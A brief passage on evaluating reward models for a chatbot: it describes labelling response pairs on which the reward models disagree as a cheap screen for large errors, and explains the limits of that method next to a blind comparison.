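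Labelling disputed pairs can reveal large errors, and what kind they are, with little effort. A developer could do this before the blind comparison to drop the weakest candidates, after checking that the disputed responses resemble the chatbot's own. It can't replace that comparison, because pairs chosen because the reward models disagree on them don't show how often the selected responses will be good. It also misses any mistake that all the reward models share.
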